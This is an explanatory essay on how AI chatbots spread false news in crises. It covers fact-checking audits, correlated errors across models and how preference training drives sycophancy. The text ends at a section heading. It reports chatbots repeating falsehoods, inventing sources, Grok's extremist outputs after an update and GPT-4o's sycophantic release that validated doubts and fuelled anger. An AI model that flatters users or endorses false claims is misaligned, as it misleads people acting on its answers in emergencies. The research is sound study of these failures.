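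The trend is uncertain because 10 claims is a small sample, and a single falsehood that most of the chatbots repeat can move the rate by several points. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a false-answer rate of 28% in June 2025 and 20% in July. The rate then rose to 35% in August, an increase nearly as large as the one over the whole year.

During the fighting between Israel and Iran, social media posts falsely claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane secretly flying into Iran. Both the tracking company and the airline denied it, but Britain's *Telegraph* and Australia's News.com.au had carried the story, so a search would find it in reputable outlets. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, report that six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether the data showed Chinese planes carrying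 military aid to Iran. Six repeated the claim as fact. The question was neutral, so agreeing with the user cannot explain the result. The chatbots more likely drew on the same mistaken coverage.

Later editions do not show a clear improvement. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for January 2026. NewsGuard again tested 11 chatbots on 10 claims for the May edition, published in June, but its public announcement gives no rate.

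Full Fact's trial used neutral questions, which are closer to what an ordinary person might ask. Over five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before Full Fact published the relevant fact-check and six afterwards. In five of the six later cases, at least one model repeated its earlier mistake. For example, Grok still treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real, and two Gemini models did the same with an AI-generated image of Earth supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission. The sixth was a new error by Grok about New York's mayor. Most of the earlier errors were not recorded again after the fact-checks, which suggests that a published correction usually helps.

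A chatbot can also reject one falsehood and supply another. Full Fact asked a Gemini model whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. The model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. An audit that checks only the main claim would count this answer as correct.

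### What counts as an error

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, uses the widest definition of an error. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions about the news, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and at least a minor one in 81%.

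The 45% figure includes sourcing problems as well as factual errors. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, and it includes links that do not support a claim and answers with no links. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%, but Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while none of the others exceeded 24%.

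The broadcasters also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' journalism where possible. Few users would give that instruction, and it gave the assistants an extra way to fail. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

The EBU study's comparison between questions is more useful than its headline figure. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The earthquake had happened about two months earlier, but its death toll had kept changing and older reports were still online. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combine articles from different dates into one misleading account. The same fault could cause an assistant to give this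 morning's evacuation zone alongside this evening's road closures.

Assistants seldom admitted that they could not answer, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. One BBC journalist complained that the AI offered explanation instead of "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'". But quality improved between the two studies. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%.

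Error rates also depend on the subject. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI audited chatbots' answers about elections and found factual errors in nearly 36% of them.

### Which rate would a user meet?

An ordinary user would not encounter the 35% error rate that NewsGuard found. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitate someone trying to produce disinformation, and all of its prompts concern a false claim, whereas most questions about the news do not. Google made a similar objection to NPR's test of foreign propaganda, calling the queries "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use.

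The objection has less force in a crisis, when more of people's questions repeat rumours. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot is wrong on 30% of questions that repeat a rumour and 10% of all others. If one question in 20 repeats a rumour, users get a wrong answer 11% of the time. If half do, as might happen on the night of an attack, they get one 20% of the time, even though the chatbot has not changed. An audit of normal use could therefore understate the error rate during a crisis.

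An error rate also has to be compared with that of the sources people would otherwise consult. Of the audits described here, only NPR's made this comparison. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives that China, Iran or Russia had promoted since December 2025 and wrote one neutral question about each and one that assumed the narrative was true. In July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

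The chatbots fully debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time, meaning they challenged it at the start, analysed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR counted only complete failures when comparing chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed in 12 of 180 answers (7%) and search engines in 18 of 120 pages of results (15%), according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. AI drafted that article and a human editor checked it, but the counts are consistent with NPR's own statement that chatbots failed less often.

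Both standards are lenient. Nearly a fifth of the chatbots' answers were neither full debunks nor complete failures. In one, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Its warning that officials had not confirmed the numbers came only in the sixth paragraph. A search page passed if it contained a single reliable link, even if the user would have clicked on another. The comparison covered only 15 narratives, and a different selection might have narrowed or widened the gap. The result still counts against the assumption that people would be safer with a search engine.

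The AI summaries above search results were less reliable than either. They debunked most of the falsehoods, but they left a falsehood unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those.

The chatbots did much better in NPR's test than on the altered BBC questions, although half of NPR's questions also had a false premise. Much of the difference is probably due to the kind of falsehood. NPR's stories were prominent and NewsGuard had already investigated them, whereas no one had published corrections of the details invented for the BBC questions. Abu-Fadel also cites work by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others that supports this explanation. The models they tested rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified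 fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had addressed, a group that includes rumours in their first hours.

### Wrong at the same moment

None of these audits measured how many users were wrong at the same moment, and their average error rates cannot show it. They come closest to showing a shared error with the Chinese cargo plane story, which six of 11 products repeated. But NewsGuard weights every product equally, so a mistake by ChatGPT counts the same as one by Pi, a much smaller chatbot, though ChatGPT's could mislead far more people.

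The BBC questions covered the same day's news, but each chatbot answered only once, so the results also don't show how answers changed as the story developed. To measure a correlated failure, an auditor would have to ask the same question repeatedly in the hours after an event, in the various wordings people use, and weight each answer by the number of users likely to receive it. The companies could estimate this more directly from their records of questions and replies.

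## How likely are many assistants to be wrong together?

Without the companies' records, researchers can still estimate the danger from how often an assistant is wrong and how strongly different users' wrong answers are correlated. Suppose again that a million people ask about the same event, but each has only a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer. If the errors are independent, about 50,000 people get a wrong answer, give or take about 220. If a single cause determines every answer, all million people get a wrong answer in one crisis out of twenty.

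The error correlation, written ρ (rho), is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. For N users who each have a probability p of a wrong answer, the variance of the number of wrong answers is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The variance measures how far the number tends to stray from its average, and the square root of the variance is the "give or take" figure. If errors were independent, the variance would be Np(1 − p). The expression in square brackets is needed because each user forms a pair with N − 1 others, and every pair that tends to err together adds a little to the variance. A million users form so many pairs that even a correlation of ρ = 0.01 raises the "give or take" figure from about 220 to about 22,000.

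The same reasoning gives the effective number of independent sources, which is how many truly independent answers would carry as much information as N correlated ones:

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The effective number of independent answers among N answers is N when the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, and one when ρ is 1. For any ρ above 0, it approaches 1/ρ as N grows. A million answers with a correlation of 0.01 are equivalent to about 100 independent ones, and a million with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about two.

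### How similar are different models' errors?

Nobody has published a value of ρ for a real crisis. Researchers have mostly measured it on exam questions, forecasts and similar tasks.

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 350 models, mainly using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On the other, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of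 no public connection between them.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it isn't a value of ρ.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured ρ directly. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between their errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

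The method inflates these correlations. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (0 or 1) from the forecast, so a surprise nobody could have foreseen gives every model a large error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. The comparison with humans is also rough, because the human range comes from earlier research by others.

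Correlated errors harm the public only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for signs that people were adopting models' answers in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards both the models' answers and the truth, and after accounting for the movement towards the truth, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models. This is weak evidence that a frightened public would also be unaffected. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and the forecasters were more accurate than any of the three models tested, so they had little reason to copy a chatbot. The comparison also used forecasts from early 2023, before any of those models existed.

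In a crisis, many people will use the same assistant, so the correlation between copies of one model matters too. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small Llama model bet against each other on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market's answer was correct 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than that of a single copy working alone (70.2%). Using 40 copies did not help. The copies could see the market price and might have followed it, but copies of four different models that answered separately had nearly the same average correlation (0.68).

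These models are small or old, but newer ones also err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two replies to a prompt was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Ten judges built from five models that anyone can download were much less accurate, but their errors were also less correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when both came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different ones.

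| Source | Answers compared | ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 10 copies of one small model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 answers from different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| Spiro | 3 companies' models, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 companies' newest models, judging replies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
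| Hossain and colleagues | 10 weaker judges, judging replies | 0.21 | 3.5 |

Two assistants can be nearly independent on one set of tasks and strongly correlated on another. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), eight models' deviations on 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's was only 0.12. In Spiro's forecasts, versions of the same two had a correlation of 0.74.

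Suppose a million people use four assistants, one of which serves half of them while the three others serve 25%, 15% and 10%. Two users picked at random then share an assistant about a third of the time. With error correlations of 0.91 within an assistant and 0.59 between assistants, the million answers are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Even if errors were uncorrelated between assistants, the answers would be equivalent to only about three independent ones, because so many people use the same product.

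### How often is every model wrong at once?

An average correlation doesn't determine how often everyone is wrong. Suppose the error rate is again 5%, but now a shared fault gives everyone a wrong answer in one crisis out of a hundred, and in the others each user independently has about a 4% chance of getting one. The correlation is then about 0.19. An error rate that varies gradually from one crisis to the next could produce the same average and the same correlation, with practically no crisis in which everyone is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves more generally that for three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail.

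Chen therefore counted how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all failed on the same problem. All of them were wrong on 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of these models predicted only 2.3%.

The question format also made a large difference. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options, there were 10 questions that no model got right. One reason is that with only a few options, at least one model in a large group is likely to guess correctly. People in an emergency ask open questions, so multiple-choice tests such as the one built from BBC stories may make joint failure look rarer than it is.

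These counts are small, and Chen's "all wrong" includes cases where the models gave different wrong answers. A user who compared those answers would at least see that something was wrong.

AI systems were failing together before chatbots became common. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine commercial systems that processed text, images or speech between 2020 and 2022. Systems that did the same job all failed or all succeeded on the same input more often than the researchers' baseline predicted. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom the other systems already handled correctly.

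### What makes assistants fail together?

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can acquire the same gaps and mistakes. Spiro found signs of this in the forecasts. Before ChatGPT's launch, the human forecasters overestimated the chance of events in much the same subjects as the models later did, especially technology. The pattern rests on only five subject areas, but it suggests that the models learned biases people already had. If so, asking an assistant is a poor way to check a belief that is already common.

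Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain why retraining corrects some shared errors but not others. They study programs that learn to classify people, for example as suitable for a loan. If an error comes from randomness in the training procedure, training again on the same data may correct it. If a rare group of qualified applicants is missing from the data, every program trained on those data may reject them. Asking an assistant the same question again probably works similarly, in that it can correct a random error but can't supply a fact missing from both the model and its search results.

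Training on human preferences may be another cause. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the answers raters preferred. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a different method, GRPO, and found that the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

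The two results are compatible. Begin and colleagues measured how closely copies of one model resemble each other, while Hossain and colleagues mostly compared different models. Preference training could make each assistant more consistent without making rival assistants more alike. The GRPO training was also very light, with 100 steps on about 200 examples, so it is weak evidence of what full commercial training does.

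One bad web page is less likely to mislead every assistant because assistants from different companies often cite different sources. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) records the web pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited for a set of questions on one day in June. Of 528 pages, 96.4% appeared in only one service's answers and none appeared in all four. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models cited quite different news sites from Google's and Perplexity's, though models from the same company cited similar ones.

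But different pages can carry the same mistake. Two newspapers may print the same agency report, so an assistant that cites one is not an independent check on an assistant that cites the other. The false story about a Chinese cargo plane probably reached several chatbots this way. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), each service also relies heavily on a small set of sites, and several assistants share some of these sites. Anyone can post on some popular sites, such as Reddit (which ranked first among the sources the paper tracked for Google's AI), so a false post could reach users of more than one product.

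Assistants can also share errors when they don't rely on a single site, as happened with questions in Hindi. Suzgun and colleagues found that the chatbots answering these questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. But English Wikipedia made up only 3.1% of the citations, so it cannot explain most of the errors.

A central update can change an assistant's behaviour for all its users within minutes. At about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI changed the software that prepared posts on X for Grok. The change accidentally restored old instructions, and Grok began to mirror the extremist views in users' posts. It praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025) describes a wave of hate speech and antisemitic tropes. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok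 team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI's apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. A test of the model alone could therefore have missed it. Not everyone who used Grok that day got an extremist reply, because the replies depended on the posts Grok was answering. Still, one change put all of its users on X at risk at once, and one decision ended the risk. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o earlier that year also showed that a company can reverse such a change centrally.

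The episode then caused a second error through search. xAI released Grok 4 the same week, and some users asked for its surname. According to an xAI statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web, found viral jokes about Grok's earlier "MechaHitler" failure and gave that name as its answer.

### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Two assistants can have correlated errors even if they have nothing in common except the questions. Suppose half of all questions are easy, and neither assistant ever gets them wrong. The other half are hard, and each assistant independently gets them wrong half the time. Each is then wrong on 25% of all questions. If their errors were uncorrelated across all questions, both would be wrong on about 6% of them. In this example both are wrong on 12.5%, and the correlation ρ is 0.33.

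In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that this problem affects much of the earlier research, including the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg co-wrote. They reanalysed the same kind of leaderboard data with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. The excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

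Jo and colleagues then found that their correction for question difficulty can hide the similarity researchers want to find. Researchers usually infer that a question is hard when many models miss it. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the correction discounts the shared errors. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated to one another. As they added other companies' models, the similarity among OpenAI's reappeared. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement. A measurement of monoculture, meaning excessive similarity between models, therefore depends on the baseline and models a researcher chooses.

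This objection seems to apply less to the newest models' correlation. Hossain and colleagues used the weaker models to estimate how hard each question was. Adjusting for that difficulty barely changed the average correlation between pairs of the strongest models (0.465 before and 0.467 after). On a second set of questions, the correlation fell only from 0.42 to 0.38. But questions that are hard for a weak model may not be hard for a strong one, so the adjustment could have missed some of the difficulty.

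In a disaster, a wrong answer does the same damage whether assistants fail together because the question is hard or because they share a blind spot, but the cause affects whether a second opinion helps. An unfolding event is a hard question for every assistant, and everyone is asking about it. On the hard questions in the example above, half the answers are still correct, so someone who asks two assistants will often see them disagree and have a reason to look further. If the assistants share a blind spot, they agree on the wrong answer and the user gets no such warning. A wider choice of assistants would help only if the new ones had different gaps.

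### What makes answers differ?

Assistants choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for Germany and for the United States. All the questions called for a list, such as recommended products or the warning signs of an illness. The first item differed between two answers from the same assistant 32% of the time. This happened even when ChatGPT ran the same search and cited the same sites.

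Switching assistants changed the answer more than repeating the question did. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala, a buffalo race, first every time, while Perplexity never mentioned it.

This variation probably helps less in a crisis than the 32% suggests. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that answers to objective questions varied less than answers to subjective ones, and whether an agency has cancelled a warning is an objective question. They also measured how much answers agreed, which doesn't show whether the answers were right. Factual answers can still vary, as Grok's did about the fake airport video, but many users got a false confirmation anyway.

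Developers can make copies of a model vary more by having it choose its words more randomly. In experiments by Begin and colleagues, a moderate increase in randomness lowered the correlation between copies from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. A larger increase lowered it to 0.21, but accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. The larger increase would be a bad choice for a tsunami warning, because more people would be wrong on average, even though everyone would be less likely to be wrong at once.

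Assistants also differ in the language of the sources they cite. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 96% of the sites that the Chinese assistant Qwen cited had Chinese titles, while 76% of ChatGPT's had English ones. A false English-language report might therefore mislead fewer of Qwen's users. This difference protects users worldwide more than it protects those in a single flooded district, because most people there speak the same few languages and search for the same local news.

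Personalisation is harder to assess. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues used the assistants without logging in, so their results leave out any effect of a user's saved history. Hsu reported on researchers studying assistants' answers about elections, who are still developing statistical methods for their data and think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. Personalisation should make the errors that neighbours see less alike if assistants adapt to things that differ from person to person, such as past conversations. But it could make those errors more alike if assistants adapt to users' beliefs and the neighbours all believe the same rumour.

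## Why would an assistant agree with a frightened or suspicious user?

An assistant tends to agree with users partly because it is trained on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer uses thousands of raters' choices between replies to build a second program, a reward model, that scores replies. Further training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Because the raters' choices are used as the measure of quality, whatever sways the raters also affects how the assistant replies.

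People tend to favour information that supports what they already believe and reasoning that leads to a comforting conclusion. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue in *Technological folie à deux* (2025) that raters may therefore approve of a reply because validation feels good. A rater who shares the user's mistake may also reward agreement because it looks correct.

### How a small preference grows

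Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training can enlarge such a preference. In the standard description of RLHF, training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose that raters who see one reply agreeing with a false belief and one correcting it pick the agreeing one 60% of the time. The usual method of turning choices into scores then gives agreement an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), so that

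odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × 1.5^β

A model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training agrees 27% of the time after training with β = 1, and 65% with β = 5. The raters are equally biased in both cases, but training amplifies their bias more when β is higher.

A model that almost never agreed to begin with changes much less, for example from 1% to only 7% when β is 5. Shapira and colleagues prove that the effect almost disappears when the model is confident of its answer whatever the user believes. That should protect well-known facts better than news from the last hour. The bias has no fixed political direction, because the reward is higher for whichever position the user has signalled.

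Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Approval training therefore leads assistants to correct many users' mistakes but reinforce others.

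Raters may favor agreement less than this account suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large datasets of people's choices between replies. Usually the preferred reply and the other reply were equally agreeable. Where they differed, the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this preference came from cases where the user was right.

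The exceptions matter more for a crisis. When users made false claims about morals or other people, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a collection of judgements from five countries, annotators preferred the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate replies to their own messages. These results fit that conjecture, but the two collections also differ in other ways.

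The tendency to agree may come from automated judges as well as human raters. These judges are language models that developers use in training to grade an assistant's replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for pleasant-sounding values, and its criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." A small Llama model trained on criteria for 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to produce the effect, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

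### How strong is the tendency now?

The Meta study also tested 14 finished models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, with 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. It counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. When the models had no information about the user, their rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so the choice of assistant matters a great deal. A developer can evidently train this tendency almost out of a model, at least for single messages of this kind.

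The average rate was also higher when users signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement (34.2%) than when they signalled openness (14.0%). Someone who writes "don't give me the official line" is therefore more likely to get agreement than someone who asks what the evidence is.

Many assistants now keep a memory of their users, such as a short profile or extracts from earlier conversations. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. All 14 models showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

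Long conversations had a smaller effect. About 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of personal conversation raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, while an equally long conversation about mathematics, science and coding slightly lowered it. What the user had revealed seems to matter more than the length of the chat. The users were invented and the conversations prewritten, so the figures describe the models' sensitivity but do not estimate how often real users get such replies.

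An assistant's stored memory of a user's belief can influence its answers even if the user does not mention the belief again. *PersistBench* (2026) pairs neutral questions with stored memories of false beliefs or extreme views, and finds that models mirror the bias without any pressure from the user. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests whether an assistant will confirm a "memory" that is not in its records. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) separates the effect of memory from ignorance by starting with questions a model answers correctly without the user's history, then counting how many answers switch to the user's bias once the history is added.

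Open disagreement sways assistants more than a user profile does. In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London published tests in which researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers about climate science, first by disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and inventing evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that about eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), adds that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. The tests covered settled science, and assistants may resist even less when a worried person rejects a reassuring answer about an unfolding event and asks again.

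Users describe the same behaviour in daily life. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 Reddit posts and their comments from the second half of 2025. One user asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague and found that it endorsed every suspicion, including ones the user later recognised as imaginary. But others complained that ChatGPT stuck to false statements and blamed them for misunderstanding. ChatGPT made this second kind of mistake when it denied Maduro's capture, and a more agreeable assistant might have done better.

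Commercial pressure could keep assistants agreeing with users. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain on a study of sycophantic assistants, an expert warns that users prefer and trust such systems even though they undermine self-criticism and the repair of conflicts.

### One update, half a billion users

A developer can quickly change this tendency for everyone who uses its assistant. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions," according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

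OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies to their own messages. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also suspected that memory had made the effect worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it broadly increased sycophancy. The Meta study provided some evidence of this under laboratory conditions a year and a half later.

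OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The update did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user data were favourable. The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured approval, which the update had made the model better at winning.

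Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. OpenAI says this removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user data looked favourable.

The repair was quick by the standards of most consumer products, but in an emergency the two days between full release and the first correction could cover the whole period in which people decide whether to leave. The update gave everyone an assistant with the same disposition, but people got different answers because what the assistant endorsed depended on what each person told it.

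### How a careful reasoner can drift

Agreement can reinforce itself over a conversation. Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations about a worrying event at work, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing a user and another playing a chatbot. More paranoia in the simulated user's messages led to more in the chatbot's replies, and vice versa. No humans took part, and the researchers had instructed both copies to adopt particular personalities, so the simulation shows a possible loop in the software but not how real people respond.

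*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a person would have to reason badly to get caught in such a loop. It imagines the user as an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises every belief exactly as much as the evidence warrants under the laws of probability.

Their model is easy to transfer to a crisis. Suppose a fire at a chemical plant starts a rumour that the tap water is poisoned, when in fact it is safe. The user begins with a prior, an initial probability that the rumour is true. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

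1. The user voices an opinion at random in proportion to current belief. Someone who is 70% sure of the rumour voices it seven times in ten.
2. The bot draws two pieces of evidence about the water.
3. With probability π, the bot gives the reply that best supports the opinion just voiced, whether or not the reply is true. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces of evidence, picked at random.
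4. The user takes the reply for an impartial report and revises the odds by Bayes' rule:

new odds of the rumour = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the rumour is true ÷ chance if it is false)

In the published simulations, the user starts out 50% confident in the rumour, and each honest piece of evidence points towards the truth 60% of the time. A reply that supports the rumour therefore multiplies the user's odds that it is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a reply against it divides them by 1.5.

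Chandra and colleagues cite 50% to 70% as a rough estimate of π for leading models. At π = 0.6, one supporting reply raises the user's confidence in the rumour from 50% to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. Confidence passes 99% once supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by twelve.

The bot's next reply depends partly on what the user says. When the user's belief in the rumour is 50%, the chance that the next reply supports it is 46%. That chance rises to 52% at 60% belief and 62% at 77%, because the user voices the rumour more often and the bot echoes it. With an impartial bot, it would stay at 40%. A single reply that supports the rumour can therefore push the user past a tipping point, which is about 57% belief for this value of π. The settings imply that, with enough rounds, about 36% of users become 99% certain of the false rumour, compared with under 1% of those who talk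 to an impartial bot. Most of the rest become confident of the truth, since the bot echoes that too.

The user does the arithmetic correctly but wrongly treats each reply as fresh evidence, when it is partly a copy of what they just said. In the researchers' simulations of 100 rounds each, even π = 0.1 produced significantly more false certainty than an impartial bot did.

Preventing the bot from inventing evidence helps but does not solve the problem. When the bot has two true pieces of evidence to choose from, at least one will favour the rumour 64% of the time, and a bot that favours agreement can report that one and omit the other. With the settings above, this restriction reduces the share of users who end up certain of the rumour from 36% to about 8%, which is still about ten times the share with an impartial bot. An assistant that cites only accurate news reports could therefore mislead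 a frightened person by leaving out the reports that contradict the rumour.

Chandra and colleagues then told users everything about the bot's strategy except how often it flatters (π). These users estimated π from the replies while also working out whether the claim was true. Far fewer reached false certainty. The rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5, but fell at higher values because constant flattery is easy to detect. A bot restricted to true facts misled these informed users more than one free to invent, probably because selective facts are harder to detect than invented ones. A public warning about sycophancy would therefore help users but not fully protect them.

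The researchers regard the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, but that holds only for someone with no other source of information. A real resident can ring the water company, and a single reliable outside report could break the loop. Most people also ask an assistant a few questions about an emergency, rather than a hundred. But they may act on far less than 99% certainty. Someone who is 70% sure that the water is poisoned will probably stop drinking it and tell the neighbours.

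### When millions hold the same belief

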